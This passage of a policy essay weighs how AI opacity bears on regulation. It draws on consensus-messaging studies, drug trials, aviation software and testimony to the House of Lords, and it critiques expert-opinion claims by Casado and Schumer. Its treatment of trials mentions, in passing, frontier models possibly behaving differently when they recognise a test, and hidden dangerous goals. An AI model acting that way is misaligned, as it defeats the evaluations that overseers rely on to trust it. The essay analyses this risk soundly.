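Telling people that experts agree raises their estimate of the agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs or their support for policy. Researchers usually report such effects as *d*, the difference in averages between people who saw a message and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation. In a 2024 paper, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested consensus messages on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised estimates of the consensus by *d* = 0.47, which puts the average reader above about 68% of the people who hadn't read it. Belief in climate change and its human causes rose by about 0.1 at most, and the effect on support for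 public action was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Adding a second message, that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, had no further effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate, vaccines and genetically modified food found the same pattern, with effects of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on people's own factual beliefs.

These were mostly single messages about subjects on which many people had already made up their minds. Opinions about neural networks may be easier to change, since few people hold firm ones, and findings about the public may not apply to a committee of legislators. But a figure such as "90% of researchers say nobody understands AI" probably won't be enough to get a bill through a parliament. People can accept the number and still doubt, sometimes rightly, that it calls for a law.

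### From "not understood" to a law

People have drawn varied conclusions from the premise that neural networks are opaque. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government by researchers who study the insides of models, states flatly that AI systems are black boxes and presents interpretability as the key to American leadership. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* similarly argues that unreliable AI will put off its intended users. Senator Schumer said in a June 2023 speech that he wanted a legal duty to explain. Capps, a witness in the same series of Senate forums as Casado, quotes that speech.

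| Who | What they wanted because AI is opaque |
|---|---|
| Schumer | A requirement that companies make their systems explain answers to users |
| Amodei | Disclosure of safety practices and limits on chip exports, but no compulsory interpretability tests yet |
| Bau Lab and the Federation of American Scientists | Support for interpretability research |
| Michael, at the Pentagon | An end to reliance on one supplier |
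| Bernie Sanders | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

Schumer and Amodei contradict each other. Amodei opposes compulsory tests for now because it is unclear what a law should ask companies to do. If he is right, nobody knows how to build what Schumer wanted to require, so the requirement would effectively ban any system it covered. Since the same premise can lead to all five of these conclusions, the arguments must depend heavily on other premises.

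Written out in full, the argument for regulation would look something like this:

1. Researchers can't predict what a frontier model will do in new situations by inspecting it, or establish that it has no dangerous hidden goal.
2. Testing, monitoring and limited use can't make up for this.
3. The harm from a failure could be serious, and much of it would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
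4. Companies won't take enough care unless a law makes them.
5. The proposed law would reduce the harm by more than it costs.
6. So governments should pass it.

Only the first premise is about interpretability, and it denies both E and F. The published evidence gives good grounds for denying F but does not settle whether E is true.

For ordinary products, the argument is most likely to fail at its second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Regulators now approve drugs mainly on the basis of patients' results in trials, whether or not anyone fully understands the mechanism. An opaque model could go through similar trials. If it passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

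Whether a failure rate of 0.03% is good enough depends on the use. With a million uses a day, it would mean 300 failures a day, which might be tolerable in a spelling checker and intolerable in a system that prescribes drugs. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The second assumption is doubtful for a frontier model, so the premise is much stronger there. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, compared language models with aviation software for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Engineers design aviation software so that they can find faults quickly, and they found the one behind the 2014 failure of British air traffic control within 45 minutes. He did not think such analysis was possible yet for language models.

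The other premises concern economics, law and values. Interpretability researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects, so even if they all agreed on the first premise and favoured a law, their agreement about the law should count for little more than other people's. The Lords accepted that models are opaque and recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk models, but they also told the government that it had focused too much on AI safety and that fears of human extinction were exaggerated.

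### From "understood" to no law

The opposite argument needs just as much help:

1. Researchers can explain how models reach their conclusions.
2. The people who deploy the models have these explanations and use them to look for dangers.
3. They fix what they find before it does harm, without a law.
4. The dangers that remain, such as deliberate misuse, don't call for a law either.
5. So governments should leave AI alone.

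The first premise was false when Casado relied on it. C had some support in 2023, mostly from small models, but he needed something closer to D. Cammarata's October 2026 essay would give him better evidence today, but readable neurons would still be far from enough.

Suppose the first premise were true. Engineers understand bridges, lifts and aircraft extremely well, and governments still regulate all of them. The Lords mention that the seat belt was invented in 1885 and that British drivers didn't have to wear one until 1983. People understood how seat belts worked throughout those 98 years, yet many who knew how to prevent the harm didn't do so. The second and third premises deny that this happens.

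The fourth premise has little to do with how well researchers understand neural networks. Even if they could explain every weight in an open model, a criminal could still download it and ask it for help with malware. Google DeepMind told the House of Lords that once a model is openly available, people can get around any safeguard on it and nobody can withdraw it.

Success in interpretability would remove one of the better objections to regulation. Amodei opposes mandatory tests because nobody knows what to require. If Casado's premise had been true and the problem had been solved by December 2023, legislators could have required every company to apply the solution, and Schumer's proposal would have been workable.

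Opponents of regulation have some arguments that don't depend on how well neural networks are understood. Le points out that start-ups rarely employ anyone solely for compliance, so reporting duties burden them more than they burden Google. The AI researcher Andrew Ng expected rules based on a model's size to crush open-source developers for the same reason.

### What an honest claim would state

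A claim about expert opinion is worth checking only if it is specific enough to be wrong. The speaker should at least state the proposition, the systems it covers, the date, the population of experts, how many of them agree, and how that agreement was measured. The speaker should also disclose what they stand to gain. The table applies these criteria to Casado's sentence and to one from Schumer's speech of 21 June 2023: "Even the experts don't always know why these algorithms produce the answers they do."

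| | Casado: "solved this problem" | Schumer: "don't always know why" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | The reasoning behind models' conclusions is now explainable, to an unstated degree | Experts can't explain some answers |
| Systems | AI models in general | "These algorithms" |
| Date | December 2023, from the statement's heading | June 2023, from the date of the speech |
| Experts | None named, only "the AI industry" | "The experts" |
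| Agreement, and how measured | Not stated | Not stated |
| Speaker's stake | His firm invests in AI companies that the rules would affect | He was promoting his own framework for AI laws |

The two claims look about equally weak on paper, but Schumer's was true and Casado's was false because Casado asserted more. Schumer needed only one answer that experts couldn't explain, and there were many in 2023. Casado needed explanations for models' conclusions in general. However, Schumer's cautious claim is too weak to support a duty to explain every answer to every user.

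An honest version of Casado's claim might have read: "In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic found readable features in a one-layer language model. Nobody has published a comparable result for a commercial chatbot, and nobody has surveyed specialists on whether the method will extend to one." If Schumer had first asked specialists, he could have said: "As of June 2023, no published method can explain an arbitrary answer from a large chatbot. I know of no survey on this, but I have asked several specialists at companies and universities, and none could name such a method."
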